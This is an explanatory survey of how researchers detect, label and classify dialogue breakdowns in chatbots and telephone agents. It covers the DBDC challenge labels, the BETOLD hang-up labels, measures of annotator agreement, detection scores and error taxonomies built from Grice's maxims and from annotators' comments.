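# Detecting and Classifying Dialogue Breakdowns in Conversational Systems

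## What a dialogue breakdown is and what a detector must decide

A dialogue breakdown occurs when a person talking with a conversational system cannot continue the conversation, or cannot continue it easily. The system, or agent, may be a text chatbot or a voice on a telephone line. It may have contradicted itself, ignored a question or asked for the same thing repeatedly. Breakdown detection means finding these points automatically, and breakdown classification means sorting them by what went wrong. An agent with a working detector can hold back a bad reply, try to repair the conversation or transfer the user to a human. Developers can also use the detector to search thousands of stored conversations for places where their agent fails.

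Agents are broadly either task-oriented or chat-oriented. A task-oriented agent helps a user complete a specific task, such as booking a flight. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe the classic design, in which the agent holds a form with slots for details such as origin, destination and date, asks questions until the slots are full, then looks up the answer in a database. A chat-oriented agent simply keeps up a conversation, with no form to fill. Many recent agents of both kinds run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can therefore write a reply to almost anything. Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) point out in *ChatChecker* that this blurs the old division.

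Much of the work on breakdowns began with chat. In October 2015, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues ran the first round of *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge* (DBDC), in which six teams built detectors for the same Japanese text chats. They chose chat because conversations go wrong there in more varied ways than in task-oriented dialogue, and they hoped this variety would lead to more general methods.

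### From giving up to finding it hard to go on

The challenge started from an older, stricter definition. *The Error Is the Clue* (Martinovsky and Traum, 2003) defines a breakdown as the specific point where one or both parties give up the conversation, "with or without completion of the performed task". In one of its examples, a woman calls an automated train-booking line. The system asks for her destination, departure point, day and time in separate questions, with pauses of several seconds in between. It then asks whether she would like it to find the trains now, which was the whole purpose of the call. Her voice goes from positive to tired to impatient. In later searches she sighs and talks over the system, and in the end she says she is done and hangs up. Under this definition, only the end of the call is the breakdown. Martinovsky and Traum call the sighs and interruptions symptoms,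 small incidents of dissatisfaction that lead up to it.

Higashinaka and colleagues cite this work but define breakdown as a situation in which users cannot proceed with the conversation, and in practice they measured something softer still. They asked annotators, people who read the transcripts and label them, to imagine themselves as the user and to give each turn by the agent one of three labels:

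- NB, not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation.
- PB, possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
- B, breakdown: it is difficult to continue.

The annotators did not have to predict whether the conversation would collapse later, which the organisers thought would be little better than guessing. The target therefore moved from an observable event to a reader's judgement of a single turn. Every conversation in the challenge's training corpus runs to exactly 21 turns, so users kept talking after the bad turns, yet annotators labelled between 16% and 19% of the agent's turns B.

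Other sources define breakdown differently. The definition on the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge's *Getting started* page covers points where users cannot continue "smoothly", which includes PB as well as B. In *BETOLD*, a dataset of telephone calls, Terragni, Guedes and colleagues (2022) cite Martinovsky and Traum for the idea that the user gives up without completing the task, but the original definition explicitly allows for completion. Comparing breakdown rates across datasets therefore requires checking what each group of researchers counted.

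The challenge's example shows what annotators had to judge. The agent opens by saying that it is nice to go shopping alone, and the user agrees. The agent adds that shopping takes time, and the user answers that window shopping is fun too. Then the agent says that it is fun to go shopping with somebody. This last turn is grammatical, friendly and on topic, but it contradicts the agent's opening remark four turns earlier. A detector that reads one turn at a time cannot catch the contradiction.

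Higashinaka and colleagues deliberately write only that the turn is "likely" to cause a breakdown, because one user may be confused by the contradiction while another may let it pass and reply that company is nice as well. Since no single judgment is certain to be right, the organisers collected labels from many annotators for each turn and used both the majority label and the distribution of votes as references.

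### Errors, failed tasks and frustration

A conversation can contain a serious fault without breaking down. Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the building opened, and it answers 1887 when the true year is 1878. The visitor thanks it and asks about the café. The answer is false, but the conversation is no harder to continue, so a breakdown detector is right not to flag it. Catching the false date requires a separate fact-checking tool.

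A dialogue breakdown is also different from a failed task. Jurafsky and Martin give task success rate as the usual measure for task-oriented agents, meaning how often the system booked the right flight or put the right event in the calendar. But a task can fail in a conversation that goes well. A patient might ask a dentist's booking line for an appointment on Tuesday, hear a clear explanation that Tuesday is full, and say goodbye without an appointment. A task can also succeed despite a bad conversation, as when a caller gets the booking after repeating a surname six times.

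Frustration is a state of the user. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition from psychology, in which frustration is the emotion that results when an obstacle prevents someone from satisfying a need. The obstacle need not lie in the conversation. A traveller who learns from an agent that the last train is cancelled may swear at the agent and then calmly accept a seat on the first train next morning. In the deployed booking system that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied, unavailable appointment times were among the things that frustrated callers. Frustration and breakdown often occur together, as the call to the train line shows, but neither reliably indicates the other.

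The usual definitions may also miss one kind of failure. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) argues that most research on breakdowns between people and AI systems has assumed a task, and so looks for misunderstood requests and stalled progress. In mental health support, the failure is often a "relational rupture", in which a person stops feeling that the other party is attuned to them. For example, someone who mentions a bereavement and receives a list of coping tips may type "ok, thanks" and feel worse, even though each turn follows sensibly from the one before. An annotator might or might not mark the list as PB, depending on how much they read into "ok, thanks".

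### The three questions

"Has this conversation broken down?" can mean at least three different things, and researchers have built detectors for each.

**Is this turn a breakdown?** This is the challenge's question. DSTC6's *Dialogue Breakdown Detection* (2017), the task description for the third edition, requires a detector to return one of the three labels for an agent's turn, along with a distribution, meaning the share of annotators it expects to choose each label. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, write a version of the same task as a function, which in simplified notation is:

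$$f(H, s) = (b, c, r)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's latest turn and $H$ is the history, everything the user and the agent said before $s$. The detector returns a label $b$, which is 1 for a breakdown and 0 otherwise; a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1; and a written reason $r$. For the shopping conversation, the history is the first four turns and $s$ is the remark about going with somebody. A good output might be the label 1, a confidence of 0.7 and the reason that the agent earlier praised shopping alone. The confidence applies to the label, so a confidence of 0.9 with a label of 0 means the detector is nearly certain that there is no breakdown. Because there are only two labels, Ghassel and colleagues count a turn as a breakdown when at least half of its annotators chose either PB or B.

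The function includes no turns after $s$, and the challenge had the same restriction. The stored conversations continued past the turn in question, but Higashinaka and colleagues forbade entrants to use the later turns because the aim was to avoid breakdowns, not to recover from them. To avoid a breakdown, an agent has to test its reply before sending it, so it can't use the user's next message ("But you just said you like going alone!"), even though that message would be excellent evidence. A detector that relied on such complaints could score very well on old transcripts and be useless as a filter. The restriction makes no sense for recovery, since by then the user has seen the bad turn and the agent may as well read the response to it.

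**Did this whole conversation fail?** A single label covers the entire dialogue. Terragni and colleagues based it on callers' behavior. They counted a call to a phone-repair booking line as a breakdown if it reached at least its eighth turn and the caller either hung up with the business unfinished or asked for a human. The minimum excludes callers who hang up at once on any machine, since no improvement to the dialogue would keep them. Because this method needs no annotators, the dataset could grow to 13,524 calls, 4,508 of them breakdowns.

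Terragni and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting label is noisy, because a caller may ask for a human without being frustrated, and that it does not show where a failed call went wrong. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also distrust such automatic signals, because frustrated users sometimes carry on and others hang up for unrelated reasons. They instead had three in-house experts label their conversations by hand.

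A detector may have to forecast whether an unfinished conversation will fail. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to do this by cutting every finished conversation after each of its turns. A ten-turn conversation yields ten examples, from the opening exchange alone to the complete text, each labelled with the final outcome. A good opening turn can therefore be labelled "fails" because of something that happened much later. A conversation can also fail gradually, without any single turn that anyone would call a breakdown, as when a hotel guest switches from cheap to expensive and back to cheap and the agent loses track. After every turn of a live conversation, the detector estimates the probability of eventual failure, and the agent steps in once that probability passes a chosen threshold.

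Nourbakhsh and colleagues report useful signals for such a forecast when only a quarter of the dialogue is visible, but *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the most telling turns tend to come later. In that study, three language models reviewed failed conversations and failed runs of software agents, and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Across five datasets, they rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant. The first such turn came, on average, between 59% of the way through and 84%, the figure for the BETOLD calls. These ratings are the models' opinions, formed after the fact, but the two findings are compatible. In the detector that Baidya and colleagues built, a general risk score rises early but is less accurate than a score based on specific telling turns, which rises much later. Earlier alerts therefore bring more mistakes,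 so a detector must also decide whether to alert now or wait.

### Classifiers, prompts and scores

A detector that returns a label is a classifier. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification as assigning a category to an input, as when a mail program separates spam from other messages. The traditional way to build a classifier is to collect examples with known labels and have a program adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

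A second way is to give a language model a prompt, which is text for it to respond to. In their prompt, Ghassel and colleagues tell the model to act as an expert on dialogue disruption, explain what a breakdown is, supply the conversation and the agent's latest turn, and ask for a verdict, a brief reason and a confidence level. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further on examples of the task. Ghassel and colleagues also fine-tuned a fairly small language model on labelled conversations from the challenge.

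To compare detectors one needs scores, and the basic ones come from counting. The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge organisers supplied a simple program that judges turns by the words in them, and published its results on 500 agent turns. Counting only the label B as a breakdown, they come to this:

| | Breakdown according to annotators | No breakdown according to annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
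| Detector raises an alarm | 76 | 155 | 231 |
| Detector stays silent | 92 | 177 | 269 |
| Total | 168 | 332 | 500 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 76 of 231, or 0.33. Recall is the share of breakdowns that the detector catches: 76 of 168, or 0.45. The two pull against each other, because a detector that raises more alarms will usually catch more breakdowns and also be wrong more often. F1 combines them in one number, by a formula that Cafiero (2023), in *Precision, recall, F1*, sets out for students:

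$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives 0.38 for the table. The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot make up for low recall with high precision. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' deployed system flagged a conversation as frustrated whenever the user's words matched a list of insults, profanities and expressions of anger. Its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, but the system's F1 was 0.01.

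Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easier to understand than F1 but also more misleading. The program in the table is right on 253 of the 500 turns, or 51%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 332 of them, or 66%, but would catch no breakdowns. F1 would not reward that detector, but it can reward one that raises too many alarms. A detector that flagged all 500 turns would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.34, for an F1 of 0.50, which is higher than that of the challenge's program.

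## Labelling conversations for breakdowns

Researchers mainly get breakdown labels by asking many people to read conversations and judge every turn by the agent, or by inferring a label from what the user did, such as hanging up. Readers produce detailed labels, but usually for no more than a few hundred conversations at a time. User behaviour gives only one rough label per conversation, but it takes almost no effort to collect and can cover every conversation the agent has.

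### Many readers for each turn

The first Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge drew on two collections. The older one, the chat dialogue corpus, holds 1,146 Japanese text chats with a chatbot that the telephone company NTT Docomo made available to developers. Higashinaka and colleagues recruited the users from dialogue researchers and their collaborators. Each chat has 11 chatbot turns, including the opening prompt. Twenty-four annotators judged each of these turns in 100 of the chats, and two or three did so in the other 1,046.

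The two parts took similar amounts of work. Twenty-four labels on each of 1,100 turns make 26,400 judgements, while two or three labels on each of 11,506 turns make between 23,000 and 34,500. Labelling more turns with the same effort meant that each turn's label was less reliable. Suppose 40% of all potential annotators would call a certain turn a breakdown. If three of them label it independently, the chance that a majority will call it a breakdown is about 35%. With 15 annotators, the chance falls to 21%. A label from three people therefore depends a good deal on which three the organisers happened to get.

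For the challenge, the organisers collected 100 new chats, 20 for development and 80 for the test. This time, members of the public recruited through the crowdsourcing site CrowdWorks held the conversations, and 30 workers on Yahoo! Crowdsourcing labelled each turn.

| | First 100 chats | Other 1,046 chats | New development set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns | 1,100 | 11,506 | 220 | 880 |
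| Annotators per turn | 24 | 2 or 3 | 30 | 30 |
| NB | 59.2% | 58.3% | 36.6% | 37.1% |
| PB | 22.2% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| B | 18.6% | 16.4% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa, three labels | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Fleiss' kappa, PB and B merged | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The annotators' definitions were very short, and only the word "smoothly" separates PB from B. Later papers tend to widen the gap when they restate the labels. Mayr and colleagues define B as difficult to continue "at all", and *Improving Dialogue Breakdown Detection with Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ng, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "total breakdown". Both are stricter than the organisers' wording. The DBDC data files use O for NB, T for PB and X for B.

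### How far the annotators agreed

Fleiss' kappa, in the last two rows of the table, measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. Take a turn that 15 annotators labelled NB, nine PB and six B. Thirty people form 435 possible pairs, and in 156 of those pairs both people chose the same label, so agreement on this turn is 156/435, or 0.36. The average of this figure over all turns is the observed agreement, $\bar{P}$. The agreement to expect by chance, $P_e$, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset match, which is the sum of the squared label shares. Kappa is then

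$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Given the shares of the three labels in the test set, two annotators would agree by chance about 33% of the time. A kappa of 0.20 therefore implies that two randomly picked annotators chose the same label about 47% of the time. For the 100 chats with 24 annotators, the same calculation gives an observed agreement of 59%, compared with 43% by chance.

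When PB and B count as one label, observed agreement on the test set rises to about 0.66, and kappa rises from 0.20 to 0.27. More than a third of the disagreements were therefore only about whether a turn was PB or B. This is unsurprising given the definitions, and it is a good reason to merge the two labels, as many later researchers do. But a kappa of 0.27 is still low, and two members of the public still disagreed about a third of the time on whether a turn causes any trouble.

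Low agreement can come from careless annotators or from a question on which careful people differ. Higashinaka and colleagues took the low figures as a sign that the task itself is highly subjective. They suggested that agreement was lower on the new chats because the older ones had been annotated by researchers, who have some notion of how a chatbot is likely to behave, whereas the general public may not.

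The same difference might explain why NB fell from about 59% of labels to 37%. People who build chatbots may tolerate an odd reply that would stop others from continuing the conversation. But the people who chatted also changed between the two collections. Dialogue researchers may type short, clear messages that a chatbot can handle, while crowd workers may ask questions it cannot answer, so the new conversations may have been worse. Because both groups changed at once, the label shares do not show how much of the fall came from stricter annotators and how much from worse conversations. To find out, the organisers would have needed one group of annotators to label a sample from both collections.

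The shift also affected the detectors. With PB and B merged, breakdowns made up about 41% of the labels in the training data and 63% in the test data. A detector that learned the breakdown rate from the researchers' labels would have predicted far too few breakdowns in the test data.

### English data and second attempts at labelling

The challenge grew over the following editions. Lin, Kundu and Ng (2020), in *A Co-Attentive Cross-Lingual Neural Model for Dialogue Breakdown Detection*, list the sizes of the official sets, which come to these totals when development and evaluation data are added together:

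| Edition | Japanese conversations | Japanese labelled turns | English conversations | English labelled turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBDC1 | 100 | 1,100 | none | none |
| DBDC2 | 300 | 3,300 | none | none |
| DBDC3 | 150 | 1,650 | 615 | 6,150 |
| DBDC4 | 296 | 3,986 | 411 | 4,110 |

The third edition, in 2017, was the first to include English, and there were problems with the English labels from the start. The conversations came from four sources, in one of which the user first read a short paragraph that served as the topic of the chat. According to the data description for DBDC, 30 crowd workers labelled each turn, some through CrowdFlower and some through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The organisers asked non-native speakers of English on CrowdFlower not to take part, but could not guarantee that they complied. They also left out check questions on CrowdFlower, which have known answers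 and are used to catch workers who click at random, because they thought the task was too subjective for any turn to have a known answer. This was a reasonable view, but it left no simple way to distinguish careless labelling from honest disagreement.

After the workshop, the organisers had the 315 conversations from two of the four sources relabelled. In the first round, annotators didn't have to label a whole conversation, but in the second they had to label every turn in a row. This "slightly increased" agreement between annotators, according to the DBDC3 dataset page, which gives no figure. The new rule makes sense, because a turn may be wrong only in that it contradicts something much earlier. Since the gain was slight, however, partial reading can't have been the main reason annotators disagreed.

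The fourth edition, in 2019, took its English conversations from an older chatbot called IRIS and from six bots that had competed in the Conversational Intelligence Challenge, another chatbot contest. Wang, Kato and Sakai (2019), in *RSL19BD at DBDC4*, report that 15 annotators labelled each English turn, half as many as before. Most of the Japanese data still had 30 annotators.

Wang and colleagues also calculated the average vote for each agent. Among the Japanese agents, TRF, which had taken part in a live competition, received NB in 69% of votes, while DIT received it in 26%. With PB and B merged, the base rate of breakdowns was therefore about 31% for TRF and 74% for DIT, under the same definitions and with 30 annotators in each case, so a base rate measured on one chatbot does not reliably predict another's. One agent, IRS, appears in both the ordinary collection and the live competition,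 with similar NB shares of 30.5% and 32.8%. The competition sample contains only 13 IRS conversations, so this is only weak evidence that the quality of the agent can matter more than the setting in which people talk to it.

The organisers later had the English data from the fourth edition (DBDC4) relabelled too, to improve agreement according to its data page. The new labels were released in 2020 as part of the development data for the fifth edition, DBDC5. Ng and colleagues report that in the training portion the majority label was B for 56.8% of turns, NB for 39.6% and PB for only 3.6%, so the three-label task had in effect become a two-label one. Breakdowns also outnumbered sound turns, which should not be true of any agent that people use by choice. Before the relabelling, PB had received about 29% of all votes on the same conversations. The new annotators may have used PB less, but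 the 29% also counts individual votes, while the 3.6% counts majority labels. If some annotators choose PB on almost every doubtful turn and a larger number choose B or NB, PB can collect many votes and almost never be the majority label.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *A Semi-supervised Learning Approach with Two Teachers to Improve Breakdown Identification*, trained their English detector on the re-annotated data but treated the 6,150 English turns of the third edition as unlabelled, citing annotation quality. They did the same with the Japanese chat dialogue corpus, because only two or three people had labelled each turn. A model they had already trained predicted new labels for the text in both datasets, and they evidently preferred these predictions to the recorded human votes.

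### 1,950 turns or 1,950 conversations?

Ghassel and colleagues describe the English evaluation data in DBDC5 as 1,950 dialogues, while Mayr and colleagues describe it as 1,950 agent turns. The difference in size is roughly tenfold, which affects how much evidence supports a published score.

Lin and Ng list 2,110 training items, 1,950 development items and 1,940 test items for the English track. These are counts of turns, since they define an item as a conversation history together with one agent turn to judge. The counts are also consistent with the fourth edition's data, which had 211 English development conversations with ten labelled turns each, or 2,110 turns. The fourth edition also had 200 English evaluation conversations, as DBDC4's *Evaluation set for DCDC4* confirms, or 2,000 turns. If five of those conversations were dropped during the second labelling, the remaining 195 would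 give 1,950 turns. If there were 1,950 conversations instead, the set would be more than three times as large as all the English data of the third edition.

By the same arithmetic, the 1,950 turns appear to be the re-annotated evaluation data of the fourth edition, which the organisers gave to entrants in the fifth for development. The official test set of the fifth edition would then be the separate group of 1,940 turns. Lin and Ng report their best results on that test set, and both Ghassel and colleagues and Mayr and colleagues compare those results with their own scores on the 1,950. Mayr and colleagues warn that the comparison is indirect because they merged PB with B, but the conversations seem to differ as well. A gap of a few points is therefore not good evidence that one detector is better than another.

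### Letting the caller's behaviour supply the label

Hiring readers to label conversations is expensive, and they can only imagine being the user. Users themselves often show what they thought of a conversation by leaving it. Terragni and colleagues built BETOLD on this idea. They point out that researchers had already tried in 2000 to predict hang-ups and requests for a human in a collection of customer calls, but that collection never became public.

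Terragni and colleagues first sorted the phone-repair line's calls into four groups by how they ended. In successful calls, the caller hung up after getting what they wanted. In the second group, the agent passed the call on without being asked, for example because of a technical fault. In the third, the caller asked for a human. The fourth group, hang-ups by the caller, included all remaining calls.

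Terragni and colleagues then plotted these endings against call length for a sample of 45,385 conversations. Callers behaved differently near the start, so the team set the cut-off at the eighth turn. They call the remaining failures "late user-initiated hang-ups or forward calls", or LUHFs.

If a caller asked for a human, the researchers then removed the request and everything after it, since a detector could otherwise score perfectly by looking for the request. They also cut off each successful call at a random point after the eighth turn to remove the confirmed booking at the end, which would have identified the call as successful just as easily.

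Finally, they sampled two successful calls for every failure, which gave them 9,016 successful calls to go with the 4,508 failures. The base rate of one third therefore reflects the researchers' sampling choice, not how often callers gave up on the agent. The calls range from eight to 34 turns and average ten. Terragni and colleagues list 2,477 late hang-ups and 2,765 late requests for a human, which add up to 5,242 failures instead of 4,508, and they do not explain the difference.

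The public version contains none of the speakers' words. For each turn, it keeps only an intent, which is a short code for what the speaker was doing, and the kinds of detail mentioned. If a caller says "My name's John", the dataset records that the caller informed the agent of something and that it was a client name. Terragni and colleagues judged it safer to delete all the text than to delete only names and numbers, which the company's software did not always recognise. In one illustrative exchange, the agent asks for the brand, model and year of a phone, and the software identifies the brand and the year but misses the model. Callers may also reveal private matters that the software has no category for.

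That protects callers, but it removes much of what a human reader would use. "No, that doesn't work" and "No! I've told you three times" might both get the same refusal code. The 91 intents preserve the course of the call, including repeated questions and refused dates, so a detector can still identify a booking that keeps repeating the same steps without progress.

### What the ending of a call leaves out

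Behavioural labels contain errors in both directions, since some callers hang up for unrelated reasons and others are furious but stay on the line because they need the phone repaired. The software may also misclassify another remark as a request to speak to a human. Terragni and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems but do not estimate how common they are, which would require someone to listen to a sample of the calls.

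Not knowing where a failed call went wrong also makes it harder to get extra training examples from failed calls. Terragni and colleagues could cut successful calls at additional random points and use the pieces as extra examples, because the earlier part of a successful call was presumably going well too. They could not do this with failed calls, because the first half of a failed call may have been good. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, whose forecasting method labels every opening portion of a conversation with its final outcome, accept the risk of mislabelling good portions in order to get more examples.

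Asking users directly avoids some of the guesswork. In *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019) used conversations from the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. Thousands of people talked with their team's agent, and many of them rated the conversation afterwards. Choi and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is a weak guide in open-ended chat, because common measures such as conversation length and topic variety do not correspond directly to how satisfied the user is at a given moment. A user may chat about films for a long time because they are enjoying it, or because the agent keeps misunderstanding which film they mean.

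Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and a single score for a whole conversation, like a hang-up, doesn't show which turn went wrong. In an example that Choi and colleagues wrote to resemble their data, the speech recogniser mishears "Brad Pitt" and the agent recommends a local bakery. The conversation never recovers, but a low rating at the end would not identify the bakery recommendation as the problem.

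### Old labels and new agents

Recent work on language-model agents still relies heavily on these datasets. In 2025, Ghassel and colleagues tested their detectors on DBDC5 and BETOLD, and Mayr and colleagues used DBDC5. The labels are convenient and allow comparison with many earlier results, but the chatbots whose turns were labelled were weak by current standards. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the user asks where the agent works, hears that it works for a company, and asks "As a what?" The agent answers, "I have a lot of friends." Current language models rarely fail so plainly and are more likely to forget a condition the user set earlier or fluently answer a slightly different question. A detector can do very well on the old turns and still miss these failures.

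Deployed agents provide more realistic conversations, but companies can rarely publish them. Alexa Prize rules prevented Choi and colleagues from reproducing real conversations, and Terragni and colleagues had to delete the words from theirs. A company that can read its own data can have in-house experts label it, as Hernandez Caralt and colleagues did for their booking system. People who know the product can recognise problems that a crowd worker would miss, but they may be as forgiving as the researchers who labelled the first challenge data.

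### Choosing labels for a project

A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it needs turn labels to learn which replies to hold back. These labels are expensive because having 15 annotators label 200 conversations with ten agent turns each requires 30,000 judgements. The conversations should ideally come from the agent that the filter will protect, since base rates in the challenge data varied widely between agents. Annotators should read each conversation from the beginning. If the budget allows only three annotators per turn, a two-to-one vote should count as an uncertain label.

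Behavioural labels suit an agent that handles many conversations and has to make a decision about each one as a whole, such as when to offer a caller a human. They work best when users come with a task, because leaving early then has a fairly clear meaning. In casual chat, people stop whenever they like, so a rating is more informative than the fact that they left. The eighth-turn rule comes from one company's repair line, so other developers need to plot their own calls and see where early refusals to talk to a machine give way to later failures. They should also keep some test data with failures at their natural rate, because a detector will raise many more false alarms for each failure it catches when one call in 20 fails than it does on BETOLD, where one in three fails.

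A team can also use callers' behaviour to choose which conversations to have annotated. If a company has 50,000 calls and money to label 300, a random sample may contain few breakdowns, so it could choose mostly calls where the caller hung up late, which should contain many. Annotators can then find the turn where each call went wrong. The sample should include some completed calls, partly to catch callers who were furious but stayed on the line.

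## Categories of breakdown and how reliably people apply them

Developers need to know what went wrong in a conversation as well as where, because an agent that ignores questions needs different work from one that contradicts itself. Researchers have therefore drawn up schemes of error types. To test a scheme, they usually have several people apply it to the same turns and measure their agreement with kappa, as they do for breakdown labels. If careful annotators often disagree on a turn's category, counts of the categories mean little, and a program trained on the labels has no consistent pattern to learn.

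### Grice's maxims in four scopes

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by following four maxims. They give as much information as is needed and no more (quantity), say what is true (quality), keep to the point (relation) and speak clearly (manner). *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2015) treats many chatbot errors as violations of these maxims. It also sorts errors by how much a reader has to look at to recognise them: the agent's turn alone (utterance), that turn and the user's message just before it (response), the surrounding conversation (context), or facts and manners outside the conversation (environment).

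Applying each maxim at the response and context scopes gave eight types of breakdown. An agent that responds to a question by changing the subject violates the maxim of relation at the response scope. The chatbot that praised shopping alone and then praised shopping with somebody violates the maxim of quality at the context scope. Eight more types, including ungrammatical turns and insults, brought the total to 16.

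Three annotators then gave each of 580 turns exactly one type. Their average kappa was 0.40 for the scope but only 0.24 for the type, and in one of the ten batches it was 0.10. The six pairs of types they confused most were the six possible pairs of the four maxims at the response scope. For example, a chatbot that is asked about its hobby may reply by asking when the user last took a trip. Because the text doesn't show whether the chatbot understood the question, one annotator may decide that it didn't (quality), while another sees only an irrelevant reply (relation).

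Grice's maxims had worked well in an earlier scheme for a flight reservation system. Higashinaka and colleagues suspected that their chatbot's turns were so far from cooperative that annotators could only guess which maxim a turn had violated. A turn might also violate several maxims at once, but annotators could choose only one. Merging the eight maxim-based types into a single "cooperativeness error" raised kappa to 0.36, but by the paper's counts that category would have held 72% of all labels, so a developer would have learned little from it.

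### Types from annotators' comments

Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues (2015), in *Fatal or not?*, started from annotators' comments on the errors. The 24 annotators of the first 100 chats in the chat dialogue corpus had left 1,511 comments on turns they labelled B. A program grouped comments with similar wording using the Chinese restaurant process. Each comment either joins an existing cluster, more likely a large one with similar wording, or starts a new one. The program repeats this for all the comments until the clusters settle, so nobody has to fix the number of types in advance.

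The comments fell into 17 clusters, which the researchers read and then named. The largest were general quality (259 comments), not understandable (194), ignore user utterance (148), ignore user question (134) and unclear intention (113). Others included contradiction, repetition and topic-change error. The smallest, social error, had four comments.

To find out which types do the most damage, Higashinaka and colleagues also measured how strongly the presence of a comment of each type was associated with the number of B labels across 556 turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. Not understandable scored 0.38, ignore user question 0.37 and unclear intention 0.36, and they called these three potentially fatal. Contradiction scored 0.14 and expression error 0.02. However, only people who had given a turn a B commented on it, so a turn with more B labels had more chances to attract a comment of any common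 type. The five highest-scoring types are also the five largest clusters, which suggests that the ranking partly reflects how common each type was.

Some of the clusters make poor categories. "General quality" barely describes what went wrong, and "analysis failure" is a guess about what happened inside the program. All the comments were about one chatbot, so the scheme omits errors that chatbot did not make. Even so, people found the scheme easier to apply than Grice's maxims. *Improving Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports a kappa of 0.44 for a revised version.

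### The integrated scheme

Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, combined the two. They kept the four scopes, with "society" in place of "environment", and replaced the maxims with a simpler distinction between form and content. At the response scope, for instance, a reply that doesn't answer a question violates form, while one that answers it but doesn't give what the user obviously wanted violates content. The examples in the table are mostly from real Japanese chats.

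| Scope | Violation of | Type | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Form | I1 Uninterpretable | A meaningless word or a fragment |
| Utterance | Form | I2 Grammatical error | A wrong verb ending |
| Utterance | Content | I3 Semantic error | "I am good at raining." |
| Utterance | Content | I4 Wrong information | The agent calls Bob Dylan a member of the Beatles |
| Response | Form | I5 Ignore question | Asked what it eats, the agent says that it likes sports |
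| Response | Form | I6 Ignore request | Asked to buy something next time, it describes a costume |
| Response | Form | I7 Ignore proposal | The user suggests talking about hobbies, and it asks about two travel destinations |
| Response | Form | I8 Ignore greeting | The user says goodbye, and it says hello |
| Response | Content | I9 Ignore expectation | Asked whether it has favourite sweets, it says only "Yes" |
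| Context | Form | I10 Unclear intention | The user likes the colour red, and the agent, which prefers apples, says that strawberries are delicious |
| Context | Form | I11 Topic transition error | It jumps from the clarinet to bread |
| Context | Form | I12 Lack of information | "I like.", with no object |
| Context | Content | I13 Self-contradiction | It has just joined a company, then says it is a housewife |
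| Context | Content | I14 Contradiction | The user names a favourite baseball league, and it replies that the user dislikes that league |
| Context | Content | I15 Repetition | It says again that it looks forward to a film |
| Society | Form | I16 Lack of sociality | It calls the people of a country foolish |
| Society | Content | I17 Lack of common sense | It says that heat stroke is good |

### Agreement when a turn has several labels

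In the test of this scheme, annotators could give a turn as many types as they thought fitted. Ordinary kappa assumes one label per person, so Higashinaka and colleagues devised a weighted version. Each annotator has a total weight of 1 for each turn and divides it equally among the types chosen. Two annotators' agreement on a turn is then

$$A = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, w'_c}{\sum_c \left(w_c^2 + w_c'^2\right)/2}$$

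where $w_c$ and $w'_c$ are the weights that the first and second annotator give to type $c$. Suppose one annotator chooses only "ignore question", and the other chooses both "ignore question" and "unclear intention". The first puts a weight of 1 on "ignore question", and the second puts 0.5 on each type. The top of the fraction is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The bottom is (1 + 0.25)/2 for "ignore question" plus 0.25/2 for "unclear intention", or 0.75. Agreement is therefore 0.67. It would be 1 if both had chosen the same set of types and 0 if the sets had nothing in common. With more than two annotators, the top and bottom are each summed over all pairs before the division.

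Chance agreement is the sum of the squared average weights of the types, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Fleiss' kappa.

The test used 599 turns by three chatbots, taken from the first two editions of the breakdown detection challenge. At least half of the 30 annotators had labelled each turn PB or B. The researchers removed three of the vaguest data-driven types and merged two others, which left 13. Two experts in language annotation and ten crowd workers then read manuals with definitions and examples, and applied all three schemes to the turns.

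| Scheme | Types | Weighted kappa, experts | Weighted kappa, crowd workers | Turns on which at least five crowd workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | 16 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 126 of 599 |
| Data-driven | 13 | 0.362 | 0.427 | 347 of 599 |
| Integrated | 17 | 0.567 | 0.488 | 507 of 599 |

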